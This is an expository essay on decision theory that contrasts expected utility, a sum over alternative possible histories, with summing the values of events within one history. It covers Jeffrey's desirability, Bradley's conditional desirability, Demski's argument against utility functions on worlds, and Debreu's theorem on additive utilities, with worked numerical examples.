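# Summing utilities within one world and averaging them across possible worlds

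## Two different sums: across possible histories and within one history

Expected utility theory is the standard account in philosophy and economics of how a rational agent chooses when outcomes are uncertain. The theory gives each possible outcome a number, its utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability that the option leads to that outcome. A rational agent picks an option with the highest expected utility.

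Expected utility is a sum over alternatives. A traveller will arrive either on time or late, and the expected utility of setting out combines the utilities of both possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. People who reason about value often calculate a different sum. They add up the values of the good and bad things that all happen in one course of events and take the total as the value of the whole, so that a week is worth the sum of what its seven days are worth. The arguments for expected utility support only the sum over alternatives. The two sums are easy to confuse because both add numbers called utilities, and an agent who confuses them can end up choosing against their own preferences.

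A world history is a complete description of how things go in everything the agent cares about. An event is one happening within a history, such as a good day, a payment or a rain shower. An outcome is whatever a decision model assigns a utility to, which may be a whole history or some coarser description. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. For example, walking home without an umbrella is a lottery over getting wet and staying dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that "event" has a different, technical meaning in the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, where it is a set of possible states of the world, such as all the states in which it rains.

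Suppose someone has two days ahead, each either good (G) or bad (B), and nothing else matters to them. There are four possible histories: GG, GB, BG and BB. Only one of them will happen, but if it is GG, both good days will happen.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The usual foundation for utility numbers is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They started with an agent's preferences between lotteries and set four conditions, or axioms, for those preferences.

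- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A in the agent's eyes, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a chance p of B, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance p of A, with C otherwise. This holds whatever C is.

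Critics have attacked continuity and independence in particular. Continuity implies that a person would accept a small enough risk of death for ten dollars, which many people deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

For a finite set of outcomes, the theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, whose expectation ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does. (The proof also assumes that a lottery whose prizes are lotteries reduces to a simple one with the same final probabilities.) The function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, so any other function whose expectation gives the same ranking has the form a·u + b, where a > 0, much as Fahrenheit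 readings are a rescaling of Celsius ones.

In an example from the encyclopedia, a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The traveller is also indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. On either scale, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, which reflects the gamble the traveller would accept in exchange for Bangkok.

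The same device shows why the theorem yields an expectation. Give the worst outcome utility 0 and the best utility 1. By continuity, every outcome in between is as good as some gamble between the best and the worst. Let its utility be the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, the agent can replace each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble and be no better or worse off. The only final results are then the best and worst outcomes. The total chance of the best one is p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …, because the ways of reaching it are mutually exclusive and so their probabilities add. A greater chance of the best outcome is better, so the agent ranks lotteries by this total, which is both an expected utility on the 0-to-1 scale and a probability.

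### The two sums side by side

The expected utility of a lottery L over histories is

EU(L) = Σ p(w) · u(w), adding over histories w, exactly one of which is actual.

The sum over events within a single history is

V(w) = Σ v(e), adding over events e, all of which occur in w.

Each term in the expectation belongs to a different possible history and is weighted by that history's probability, with the weights adding up to 1. The terms in V(w) all belong to one history and are not weighted by probability.

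Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem yields the expectation because it starts from a ranking of lotteries over outcomes. Their axioms don't refer to anything inside an outcome, so the proof is the same whether A, B and C stand for cups of coffee or entire lifetimes. The theorem therefore doesn't include the function v or any claim that u(w) equals a sum of its values.

Independence does not imply that the values of goods within one history add up. It requires that the comparison between A and B never depend on C, where C is an outcome that might occur instead of either. Goods that occur together can still enhance or spoil one another. *The Early Debates*, a page on the HET Website about the history of economic thought, uses two travel agencies to answer an objection based on such interactions. A customer prefers a ticket to Paris to a ticket to London. One agency offers a chance of the Paris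 ticket and the other a chance of the London ticket, but either might instead give the customer vouchers for London theatres. The vouchers are more use to someone going to London, but the customer would never get them together with a plane ticket, so the possibility of vouchers gives no reason to switch agencies. A London ticket together with the vouchers would be a further outcome with its own utility, and independence puts no limit on how far that utility exceeds the utilities of the ticket alone and the vouchers alone.

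*How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati, 2016) recounts that Paul Samuelson, an economist at MIT, was at first a severe critic of the theory. He eventually defended its independence axiom on the ground that a coin must come up either heads or tails, never both. This defence works only for outcomes that exclude each other. Two good days can both happen in the same history, so the best-known reason for accepting independence gives no reason to expect their values to add.

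### Two days, and a gamble

Suppose that the person with two days ahead mainly wants at least one of them to be good, and has these utilities:

u(GG) = 10, u(GB) = u(BG) = 8, u(BB) = 0.

The 0 and the 10 are arbitrary choices of scale, but once they are set, the 8 is a fact about the person. It means that one good day for certain is exactly as good for them as an 80% chance of GG and a 20% chance of BB, since 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The 8 is the utility of the whole history GB, including the bad day, not a measure of how enjoyable the good day is.

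Now suppose an adviser sees that BB has utility 0 and that one good day raises the utility to 8. The adviser concludes that each good day is worth 8 and adds up the values of the good days.

| History | The person's utility | The adviser's sum |
|---|---|---|
| GG | 10 | 16 |
| GB | 8 | 8 |
| BG | 8 | 8 |
| BB | 0 | 0 |

Both columns put the four histories in the same order, so the mistake shows only when the choice involves a gamble. Suppose the person can have GB for certain or take a gamble with a 60% chance of GG and a 40% chance of BB. The adviser calculates 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 0 = 9.6, which is more than 8, and recommends the gamble. By the person's own utilities, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is less than 8, so the person should refuse. Accepting would mean giving up a guaranteed good day for a 40% risk of having none, the outcome this person most wants to avoid.

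The adviser recommends the gamble whenever the chance of GG is above 50%, but the person wants it only above 80%, so the advice is wrong everywhere between those figures, not just at 60%. The adviser handles probability correctly but is wrong to value GG at 16 by adding the values of two good days. If one good day is as good as an 80% chance of GG, that sum makes GG as good as a 160% chance of GG, which is impossible.

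Adding utilities also makes the answer depend on where the zero is set. The theorem allows us to subtract 8 from every utility, which leaves GG at 2, GB and BG at 0, and BB at −8. The gamble now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−8) = −2, against 0 for GB, so the person still refuses it by the same margin. But the sum of u(GB) and u(BG), which was 16 when GG was 10, is now 0, below GG's 2. Subtracting 8 from every utility doesn't change how expected utilities compare, because the probabilities sum to 1 and every expectation therefore falls by exactly 8. A sum of two utilities falls by 16. The adviser could avoid this problem by adding only the improvements over BB, which are the same on both scales. But those improvements are 8 and 8, while the improvement from BB to GG is 10, so the adviser would be repeating the original mistake.

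Summing can also undervalue a history. Suppose a climber needs two good days in a row to reach a summit, and GB and BG each have utility 2, while GG still has 10 and BB has 0. Adding 2 for each good day gives GG only 4. An adviser who relied on that sum would choose one sure good day, with utility 2, over a 40% chance of GG (0.4 × 4 = 1.6). But the climber's own utilities favour the gamble, because its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

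### Four hundred small pleasures

*Pinpointing Utility*, an online essay on what utility numbers mean, gives a more fanciful example, in which a wizard can turn a person into a whale for a day. The essay sets the value of a normal day at 0 and that of a normal day with one small extra pleasure at 1. Suppose that the day as a whale then has a value of 400. This means that the person is indifferent between a normal day with the extra pleasure for certain and a 1-in-400 chance of a day as a whale, with a normal day otherwise. It doesn't follow that 400 of the small pleasures would be as good as the day as a whale, since the essay's narrator would be tired of them by about the fifteenth.

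Inferences from one gamble to another are valid. In another of the essay's cases, a person finds a tasty sandwich as good as a 1-in-500 chance of being a whale tomorrow, and also as good as a 30% chance of sun instead of the usual rain. It follows that a certain sunny day is as good as a 1-in-150 chance of being a whale. But a day with two sandwiches need not be as good as a 1-in-250 chance, because the comparison was for the first sandwich and a second may add less. A sandwich combined with a 30% chance of sun need not be worth that much either, since the person may have grown up with a horror of eating bread in the sun.

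The essay makes a similar point about length of life, using a gamble that doubles a person's remaining years with probability 60% and kills them otherwise. If every year added the same utility, the gamble would be worth 1.2 times the years the person already expects, and they ought to take it. Someone who refuses therefore does not have a utility function that counts every year the same. The essay adds that arguments that don't involve uncertainty cannot show that a utility function must do so. This is correct in the sense that utilities represent a person's preferences among gambles, but such an argument might still change those preferences, and the person's utilities would then change too.

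*Pinpointing Utility* summarizes its advice as a rule that utilities can only be compared or averaged by probability. Taken literally, this is a little too strict. Ratios of utility differences are also meaningful, because they stay the same under every change of zero and unit, and the essay's figure of 400 depends on such a ratio. But the rule is correct about adding up the utilities of separate goods, which is invalid unless the agent's preferences have some special structure that allows it.

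### Additive utilities are coherent but special

Some people's preferences do have that structure. A second person facing the same two days may care only about the number of good days, with u(GG) = 16, u(GB) = u(BG) = 8 and u(BB) = 0. The adviser's table is accurate for this person, and the 60% gamble is the better choice. Their utility function is additive, meaning that the utility of a history is the sum of the subvalues of its parts. A part's subvalue is the fixed amount it adds to the history's utility, whatever the other parts are like. For this person, a good day adds 8 whether the other day is good or bad. For the person who mainly wants one good day, a good second day adds 8 after a bad first day but only 2 after a good one, so it has no constant subvalue.

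Both people are coherent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. The theorem holds in both directions, so whatever numbers we assign to the four histories, ranking lotteries by the expectation of those numbers satisfies all four axioms. Coherence therefore permits additive utilities but does not require them.

Additive utilities are a special case of the utilities a coherent agent can have. With two days, additivity means that u(GG) + u(BB) = u(GB) + u(BG). The second person's utilities satisfy this equation, with 16 on each side, but the first person's do not, since the two sums are 10 and 16. With ten days there are 1,024 histories, and a coherent agent may give each of them any utility. An additive agent chooses only eleven numbers: the utility of ten bad days, and the amount that a good day adds in each of the ten positions. These determine the utility of every other history.

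An agent whose utilities are not additive can still assign a value to a single event by averaging the utilities of the histories that contain it. For the person who mainly wants one good day, a good first day would have a value between 8 and 10, depending on how likely the second day is to be good as well.

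## The utility of an event as an average over histories

Suppose a good first day is followed by a good second day with probability p. For the person who mainly wants one good day, the average utility of a good first day is then 10p + 8(1 − p), or 8 + 2p. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey based a complete decision theory on averages like this in *The Logic of Decision* (1965).

Jeffrey's agents have beliefs and desires about propositions. A proposition is anything that can be true or false, and we can identify it with the set of histories in which it is true. For example, the proposition that the first day is good is the set containing GG and GB. An agent gives every proposition a probability, and gives every proposition with a probability above zero a desirability, which measures how good it would be for the proposition to be true. Acts have desirabilities too, because Jeffrey treats an act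 as a proposition that the agent can make true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

### Jeffrey's axiom

Let A and B be propositions that cannot both be true, each with a probability above zero. Jeffrey's axiom for desirability is

Des(A or B) = [P(A)·Des(A) + P(B)·Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The right-hand side is a weighted average. A's weight is P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)], the probability of A given that one of the two is true, and B has the remaining weight. In *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, Richard Bradley (2006) sums up the idea behind the axiom with the slogan that no prospect is better than the best way it could come about, or worse than the worst way.

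In a model with finitely many histories, every proposition is a list of histories joined by "or", and the histories exclude one another. Applying the axiom repeatedly therefore gives, for any proposition E,

Des(E) = Σ P(w given E) · u(w), adding over the histories w in which E is true.

The desirability of an event E is a sum over alternatives, like expected utility, but it includes only the histories that contain E and scales up their probabilities so that they add up to 1. The desirability of a single complete history is its utility.

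A proposition does not become more desirable by being true in more histories. Suppose the four histories are equally likely. "At least one day is good" is true in three of them, with utilities 10, 8 and 8, so its desirability is their average, 26/3, or about 8.7. "The first day is good" is true in only two, with utilities 10 and 8, but has a higher desirability of 9.

We can also average over alternatives that are less specific than complete histories. In the encyclopedia's example, we can divide the proposition that it is raining by whether we go to the beach, or much more finely by how many millimetres fall per hour. Each part may still be uncertain in many ways, in which case its desirability is also an average. So Jeffrey doesn't need the usual distinction between the utility of final outcomes and the expected utility of gambles.

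We can understand desirability as the value of a piece of news. The news that the first day will be good is welcome partly because of what it suggests about the second. If good weather tends to last and p is 0.9, a good first day has a desirability of 9.8. If a good day is usually followed by a bad one and p is 0.1, its desirability is 8.2. The person's preferences among the four histories are the same in both cases.

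Jeffrey's rule is to choose the act with the highest desirability. Causal decision theorists object that an act can be good news without bringing about anything good. This dispute does not affect how desirability is calculated. The online essay *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* separates the framework for describing an agent's beliefs and preferences from the rule for choosing an act. The discussion below the essay mentions causal theories by James Joyce and by Bradley that use Jeffrey's framework.

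### Conditional desirability

We have to choose a zero before we can ask whether desirabilities add. Bradley gives a desirability of 0 to the tautology, which is true in every history. The agent learns nothing from a tautology, so a positive desirability means that a proposition is better than what the agent already expects, and a negative one means that it is worse. To set this zero, we subtract the average utility of all the histories from every desirability. With the four histories equally likely, that average is (10 + 8 + 8 + 0)/4 = 6.5.

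| Proposition | Average utility | Normalised desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Tautology | 6.5 | 0 |
| The first day is good | 9 | 2.5 |
| The second day is good | 9 | 2.5 |
| Both days are good | 10 | 3.5 |
| The first day is bad | 4 | −2.5 |
| Both days are bad | 0 | −6.5 |

Bradley then defines the desirability of Y given X as Des(X and Y) − Des(X), when the tautology has desirability 0. Rearranging the definition gives

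Des(X and Y) = Des(X) + Des(Y given X).

This holds for any utilities and any probabilities, as long as X and Y have some chance of both being true, because it is the definition of Des(Y given X) with one term moved to the other side. The definition is natural because learning X rules out the histories without X, and the average utility of the remaining histories becomes the agent's new baseline. Des(Y given X) is the improvement over that baseline from also learning Y, which equals the average utility of the histories containing both X and Y minus the average utility of the histories containing X.

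Probability has a similar law, P(X and Y) = P(X) · P(Y given X). Multiplying P(X) by P(Y) is a mistake when X makes Y more or less likely. Similarly, adding Des(X) to Des(Y) is a mistake when learning X changes how much better or worse Y would make things, because the sum measures both pieces of news from the baseline the agent had before hearing either. The sum is correct exactly when Des(Y given X) equals Des(Y). In the two-day example, a good second day has a desirability of 2.5, but its desirability given a good first day is only 3.5 − 2.5 = 1.

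### Two sources of failure

The gap between 2.5 and 1 comes from evaluative dependence, meaning that how much one event adds to a history's utility depends on whether the other event occurs. The four histories are equally likely, so a good first day gives no information about the second. But it makes a good second day matter less, because this person already has the one good day they mainly wanted. Adding the two desirabilities gives 5, but nothing in this example can have a value that high, because even the best history is only 3.5 above the average.

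When two events are probabilistically dependent, adding their desirabilities can give the wrong result even if utilities are additive within each history. Suppose each good day adds exactly 5 to a history's utility, so that GG (two good days) has 10, GB and BG have 5, and BB has 0. Suppose also that the two days always match, with GG and BB each having probability 1/2. The average utility is then 5. If either day is good, the history must be GG, so a good first day and a good second day each have a normalised desirability of 10 − 5 = 5. The event that both days are good also has 5, not the 10 that adding would give, because it occurs in exactly the same history.

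In this case, a good first day has a desirability of 5 because it brings two improvements over what the agent expected. The day itself is worth 2.5 more than expected, because the agent had an even chance of getting 5 or 0 from it. It also guarantees a good second day, which adds another 2.5. The desirability of a good second day includes the same two improvements, so adding the two desirabilities counts each improvement twice. Once the agent knows that the first day is good, news of a good second day has a desirability of 0.

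The two kinds of dependence can also cancel out. For the person who mainly wants one good day, this happens when GG and BB each have probability 1/7 and GB and BG each have probability 5/14. A good first day now lowers the chance of a good second day from 1/2 to 2/7. The average utility is 50/7, and each good day has a normalised desirability of 10/7. The normalised desirability of GG is 10 − 50/7 = 20/7, exactly the sum of the values for the two good days. This equality is a coincidence and disappears if the probabilities change slightly. A correct sum in one case therefore doesn't show that the agent's utility function is additive.

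### When the desirabilities do add

The sum is reliable when utility is additive and the days are independent. Let the utility of a history be v₁ + v₂, where v₁ depends only on the first day and v₂ only on the second. If we learn how the first day goes, we know v₁, and the average of v₂ stays the same because the days are independent. The normalised desirability of the first day's result is therefore v₁ minus the average of v₁. Similarly, the second day's is v₂ minus the average of v₂. Their sum is the utility of the history minus the average utility of all histories, which is the history's normalised desirability.

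If each good day adds 5 to a history's utility and the four possible histories are equally likely, each good day has a normalised desirability of 2.5 and both together have 5, the sum of the two. This additivity depends on the choice of zero. On the original scale, a good first day has an average utility of 7.5, as does a good second day, and adding these would give 15 for a history whose utility is 10.

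Even when the days are independent, the desirabilities of single events do not determine the desirability of the events together. The climber from the earlier example has utilities of 10 for GG, 2 for GB and BG, and 0 for BB. If the four histories are equally likely, the climber's average utility is 3.5 overall and 6 given a good first day. A good day therefore has a desirability of 2.5 for the climber, the same as for the other two people.

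| Person | Each good day | Both good days |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly wants one good day | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Values every good day equally, at 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Needs two good days for the summit | 2.5 | 6.5 |

Someone who knew only the middle column, and that the days were independent, could not tell these people apart without also knowing how each person values the combinations.

### Conditional promises

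In Bradley's theory, desirabilities always add for one kind of conjunction. He extends Jeffrey's propositions to include conditionals, such as "if it rains, I have an umbrella". The desirability of "if X, then Y" is P(X) · Des(Y given X), since the conditional matters only if X is true. Bradley also assumes as an axiom that when the conditions of a set of conditionals cover every possibility without overlapping, the desirability of their conjunction is the sum of their separate desirabilities.

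Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, with desirabilities of −3 and 3. An umbrella would raise a rainy day from −3 to 1, and a sun hat would raise a dry day from 3 to 5. The promise of an umbrella if it rains is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the promise of a hat if it is dry is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, so together they are worth 3. Averaging over the weather with both promises in place gives the same result, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.

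Adding the values of the two promises amounts to averaging over alternative histories, not summing within one world, even though both promises can hold in the same history. Only one promise ever has any effect, because it cannot be both rainy and dry, so each improves a different set of histories.

Bradley uses conditionals to define the sum of two desirabilities, an idea he takes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose an agent doesn't care how a fair coin lands, and that getting C on heads and nothing new on tails is exactly as good for the agent as getting A on heads and B on tails. The desirability of C is then the sum of the desirabilities of A and B. C is generally not the same as having A and B together. For the person who mainly wants one good day, the desirabilities of the two good days sum to 5, but having both has a desirability of only 3.5.

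### A large flat can be bad news

Even when utility is additive, desirability differs from subvalue, the fixed amount that one part adds to a history's utility. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains the difference in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* with the example of someone looking for a flat who cares only about its size, location and monthly rent. The utility of a flat is the sum of a subvalue for each. A size of 40 square metres might contribute 1, a central location might contribute 2, and a rent of £500 might contribute −1, for a total of 2.

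A flat of 200 square metres would have a high subvalue for size. But learning that they will live in one might be bad news for a person, because such a flat is likely to be expensive and far from the centre. The desirability of living there is an average over the possible locations and costs, weighted by how likely the person thinks they are. The subvalue measures what the size contributes when location and cost are held fixed, and doesn't depend on the person's beliefs.

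A simplified numerical example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose only size and rent matter. A large flat adds 4 to utility compared with a small one, and a high rent subtracts 6 compared with a low one.

| Flat | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Large, high rent | 0.45 | −2 |
| Large, low rent | 0.05 | 4 |
| Small, high rent | 0.05 | −6 |
| Small, low rent | 0.45 | 0 |

The average utility is −1. The average for large flats is (0.45 × −2 + 0.05 × 4)/0.5 = −1.4, so a large flat has a normalised desirability of −0.4. The person would rather have a large flat than a small one at either rent, but would be sorry to hear that their flat will be large. Low rent has a desirability of 1.4, so the desirabilities of "large" and "low rent" add up to 1, but a large flat at a low rent has a desirability of 5.

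Someone comparing two flats whose rents they already know should use the subvalue of size. If they have only heard that their flat will be large, desirability measures how good or bad that news is. Every proposition with a probability above zero has a desirability, whatever the agent's preferences are like, but a part has a subvalue only if it adds the same amount in every combination. This requires more than separability, which is the condition that the ranking of some parts never depends on what the others are.

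### Desirability without complete worlds

So far, the desirability of an event has come from the utilities of complete histories. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that preferences over events can be basic instead. He argues against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical description of the universe, an agent's preferences come from a utility function on worlds, and that function is computable, meaning a program could calculate its value to any desired precision.

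Demski's alternative is the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, which starts with the agent's ranking of propositions. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s that any suitable ranking can be represented by a probability function and a desirability function. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and "A or B" must fall between A and B when the two are incompatible.

The ranking must also satisfy Impartiality, a condition that in effect tests whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose that A and B are incompatible and equally desirable, and that R is a better proposition incompatible with both. If "A or R" is exactly as good as "B or R", then A and B must be equally probable. Otherwise, the option containing the less probable one would give R more weight and so be better. The two options should then also be equally good when any other proposition replaces R.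 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jeffrey as admitting, "The axiom is there because we need it."

Bolker's theorem also assumes that we can always divide a proposition into more specific ones, for instance by adding how some coin would land. So there is no complete description of a world for a utility function to apply to. For any events E and A, the desirability of E must still be the weighted average of the desirabilities of "E and A" and "E and not A", when both are possible. Demski treats this as a consistency condition on preferences, not as a way to calculate them from something more basic. He finds it hard to believe that people have even approximate utility functions on worlds, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

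His main example is a button that an agent can push on any day. Pushing it gives a utility of 10, whatever the day, and never pushing it gives −10. We can write a history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the push and a 0 on every other day. A program that reads the string can output 10 as soon as it finds a 1. But if the string is all zeros, the program can never safely output −10, because however many zeros it has read, the next digit might be a 1. The utility function is therefore not computable, even though it is easy to state.

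An agent who works with events can avoid this problem by giving "I never push the button" a probability and updating it. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 for never pushing the button, 1/4 for pushing it on day one, 1/8 for day two, and so on. The overall desirability at the start is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. This average keeps utilities on their original scale. After one day without a push, the probability of ever pushing falls to 1/3 and the desirability to about −3.3. After two days they are 1/5 and −6. Each update needs only a little arithmetic. Pushing the button today has a desirability of 10, so such an agent would push it immediately, as Demski notes.

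A reviewer commenting on the post *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* agreed that it is unnatural to define preferences in terms of quarks, but denied that the solution is to give up utility functions. The reviewer argued that a utility function can apply to histories described in whatever terms the agent cares about, such as human welfare. The reviewer also thought the post's framework was incomplete, because it doesn't specify the language in which the agent forms propositions or how the propositions' desirabilities change as the agent makes observations.

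The reviewer also gave a version of the button example in which working with events does not help. Someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pushed on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. We can simulate this process day by day, but the probability that the button is ever pushed is the probability that a random program eventually stops, and no program can calculate that number to arbitrary precision. An agent who needed this probability to evaluate the future would be no better off with events than with complete histories. Demski's example therefore shows only that desirabilities can be computable when the utility function is not.

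Another commenter suggested describing the problem with only two outcomes, "pushed at some time" and "never pushed". A utility function on those two outcomes is obviously computable. Demski replied that the agent observes one day at a time, so two outcomes are too few to represent its observations. He also described a harder version in which each day brings its own small reward and the two-outcome description no longer works.

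Another objection was that preferences like these can leave an agent with no best plan. For example, if pushing the button on day n were worth 10 − 1/n, each day would be better than the last, but waiting forever would be worst of all. Demski suggested that an agent might aim to limit its losses instead of finding a perfect plan, but said he had not worked this out.

For harder cases, Demski prefers a theory called logical induction, in which an agent revises its estimates over time so that nobody can easily exploit them with bets. He acknowledges that such an agent might put off pushing the button forever while always believing it will eventually do so. In the comments, he also concedes that his post makes a weak case against utility functions in general, and shows only that one view that includes them has a plausible alternative. The discussion does not undermine the more limited conclusion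 that an agent can have coherent preferences over events without first evaluating complete worlds.

Even if events have values of their own, it does not follow that the value of a world is the sum of the values of its events. The consistency condition that Demski keeps relates the value of E to the values of "E and A" and "E and not A", and only one of these can be true. For events that can occur together, the only law in his framework is the one that uses conditional desirability. The three people who each give a good day a desirability of 2.5 all satisfy his condition, even though they disagree about the value of two good days.

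Starting from events makes sums less secure, because Bolker's theorem does not fix the probabilities and desirabilities uniquely. For example, if the four histories are equally likely for the person who values every good day at 5, we can multiply each proposition's probability by 1 + Des/10 and divide its desirability by the same number.

| Proposition | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
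|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both days are good | 0.25 | 5 | 0.375 | 3.33 |
| Only the first day is good | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Only the second day is good | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both days are bad | 0.25 | −5 | 0.125 | −10 |
| The first day is good | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 2 |

The new numbers satisfy Jeffrey's axiom and rank all propositions in the same order as the old ones. With the old numbers, two good days have a desirability of 5, the sum of 2.5 for each day. With the new numbers, they have a desirability of 3.33, but the desirabilities of the separate days sum to 4. The person's ranking of events therefore determines whether desirabilities add only when combined with something that fixes the probabilities, such as lotteries with known chances or the conditional propositions that Bradley adds.

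## When the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts

A person who knows exactly what each option would bring doesn't need probabilities to choose between them. Someone choosing between two flats they have already visited, for example, compares two certain outcomes. Many people do this by listing pros and cons, giving each a number and adding the numbers up. This method can work only if the items on the list don't overlap and the person's preferences have a particular structure.

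### Counting an advantage twice

In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz describes someone choosing between a small central flat at £800 a month and a larger suburban flat at £600. They score each flat for location, size and cost.

| | Small central flat | Larger suburban flat |
|---|---|---|
| Location | +2 | −2 |
| Size | −1 | +3 |
| Cost | −3 | −1 |
| Total | −2 | 0 |

The suburban flat wins by 2. Now the person adds a line for the length of the commute and another for how late they could get up. The central flat scores +1 on each and the suburban flat −1. The totals become 0 and −2, so the central flat wins by 2, although neither the flats nor the person's wishes have changed.

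On the original list, the central flat led by 4 on location. The new lines increase that lead to 8. But the location was good partly because the commute is short, and the short commute is what lets the person get up later, so the person has counted one advantage three times.

To check whether two items overlap, we can ask how much one adds beyond what the other's score already includes. If a flat's +2 for location covers the benefit of living near work, a shorter commute adds nothing. The person could also split the +2, giving 1 to the commute and 1 to having shops and friends nearby. A longer list does no harm as long as it counts each advantage only once. Items can overlap even when one doesn't logically imply the other, as with a good location and a short commute. Correlated items can also belong on separate lines, as location and cost do, although central flats tend to cost more.

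In the earlier example of two good days that always come together, the agent double counted because of their beliefs about the days. Here the person knows everything about both flats, and the mistake comes from how they divided the flats up.

### Weak and strong separability

Parts that don't overlap can still interact. Schwarz describes each flat by a list of attributes, such as (40 m², central, £500), and assumes the list covers everything the person cares about. The person ranks these lists without considering gambles. Two conditions on the ranking are important.

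- Weak separability: when two lists differ in only one place, their ranking never depends on what they have in the other places.
- Strong separability: when two lists differ in any number of places, their ranking never depends on what they have in the remaining places.

Someone who cares about equality can violate both. Suppose they rank lists of four people's levels of pleasure. They prefer (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 8), and they prefer (8, 8, 8, 8) to (8, 8, 8, 2). Whether it is better for the fourth person to have 2 or 8 depends on what the other three have.

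Preferences can also be weakly separable without being strongly separable. The numbers below rank eight flats, from 8 for the best to 1 for the worst.

| Flat | £400 a month | £500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m², near the beach | 8 | 4 |
| 40 m², near the beach | 7 | 2 |
| 50 m², central | 6 | 3 |
| 40 m², central | 5 | 1 |

Other things being equal, this person always prefers more space, the beach and a lower rent, so their preferences are weakly separable. But when they have to trade space against the beach, they choose a small beach flat over a large central one if both cost £400, and the central one if both cost £500. Perhaps the higher rent would leave them too little money to go out, so space at home would matter more.

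No subvalues can add up to this ranking. The size and location of the small beach flat would need a higher total subvalue than those of the large central flat when both rent for £400, but a lower one when both rent for £500. The subvalue of the rent can't explain the reversal, because it adds the same amount to both flats in each comparison. The same reasoning applies to any list, so a person whose ranking comes from a sum of subvalues must have strongly separable preferences.

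### Debreu's theorem

The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that strong separability also guarantees a sum, given some further conditions. A ranking has an additive representation if we can find a subvalue function for each part, V₁ to Vₙ, such that the totals

U(A₁, …, Aₙ) = V₁(A₁) + … + Vₙ(Aₙ)

rank the lists exactly as the person does. Debreu's theorem applies under four conditions.

- The person's ranking is complete and transitive.
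- The ranking is continuous, so a small enough change to a list never reverses a strict preference.
- Each part can vary without gaps, as rent and floor area can, and every combination of the parts is possible.
- At least three parts make a difference to the ranking.

Under these conditions, the ranking has an additive representation if and only if it is strongly separable.

We can derive the subvalues by measuring changes in one part against changes in another. Suppose a flat-hunter thinks an increase in size from 40 to 50 m² would exactly make up for a rise in rent from £500 to £600, and that an increase from 50 to 65 m² would exactly make up for the same rise. These two increases in size must then have equal subvalues, because each makes up for the same rise in rent. We can repeat this procedure with smaller changes in rent to build a scale for size as fine as we like.

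This scale would be useless if another way of measuring gave a different one. Suppose the flat-hunter would also move from 1 km to 2 km from the centre in exchange for the step from 40 to 50 m². We need the step from 50 to 65 m² to make up for that extra kilometre too, and strong separability ensures that it does:

1. A flat with 40 m², at 1 km and £500, is exactly as good as one with 50 m² at 2 km and £500. It is also exactly as good as one with 50 m² at 1 km and £600.
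2. For flats of 50 m², being at 2 km for £500 is therefore exactly as good as being at 1 km for £600.
3. By strong separability, the same is true for flats of 65 m².
4. A flat with 65 m² at 1 km and £600 is exactly as good as one with 50 m² at 1 km and £500, since the step from 50 to 65 m² makes up for the extra £100.
5. So 65 m² at 2 km and £500 is exactly as good as 50 m² at 1 km and £500, and the step from 50 to 65 m² makes up for the extra kilometre.

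The argument needs a third part, because it compares rent with distance while holding size fixed.

Continuity and the absence of gaps are also important. Suppose a flat may or may not have each of five features, a, b, c, d and e. Someone prefers d to a and c, prefers b and c to a and d, prefers a and e to c and d, and prefers a, c and d to b and e. If each feature had a fixed subvalue, we could add up these four comparisons. The preferred sides and the other sides each contain a, c and d twice and b and e once, so the same total would have to be greater than itself. Yet a complete, strongly separable ranking of all 32 combinations can include these four preferences.

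When Debreu's conditions hold, the additive representation is unique except for the zero of each subvalue function and the unit they share. Schwarz sees this as a possible answer to ordinalists, who think that utility numbers represent only the order of outcomes. If rational preferences are strongly separable and we accept only additive utilities, a person's ranking of certain outcomes determines how far apart those outcomes are in utility.

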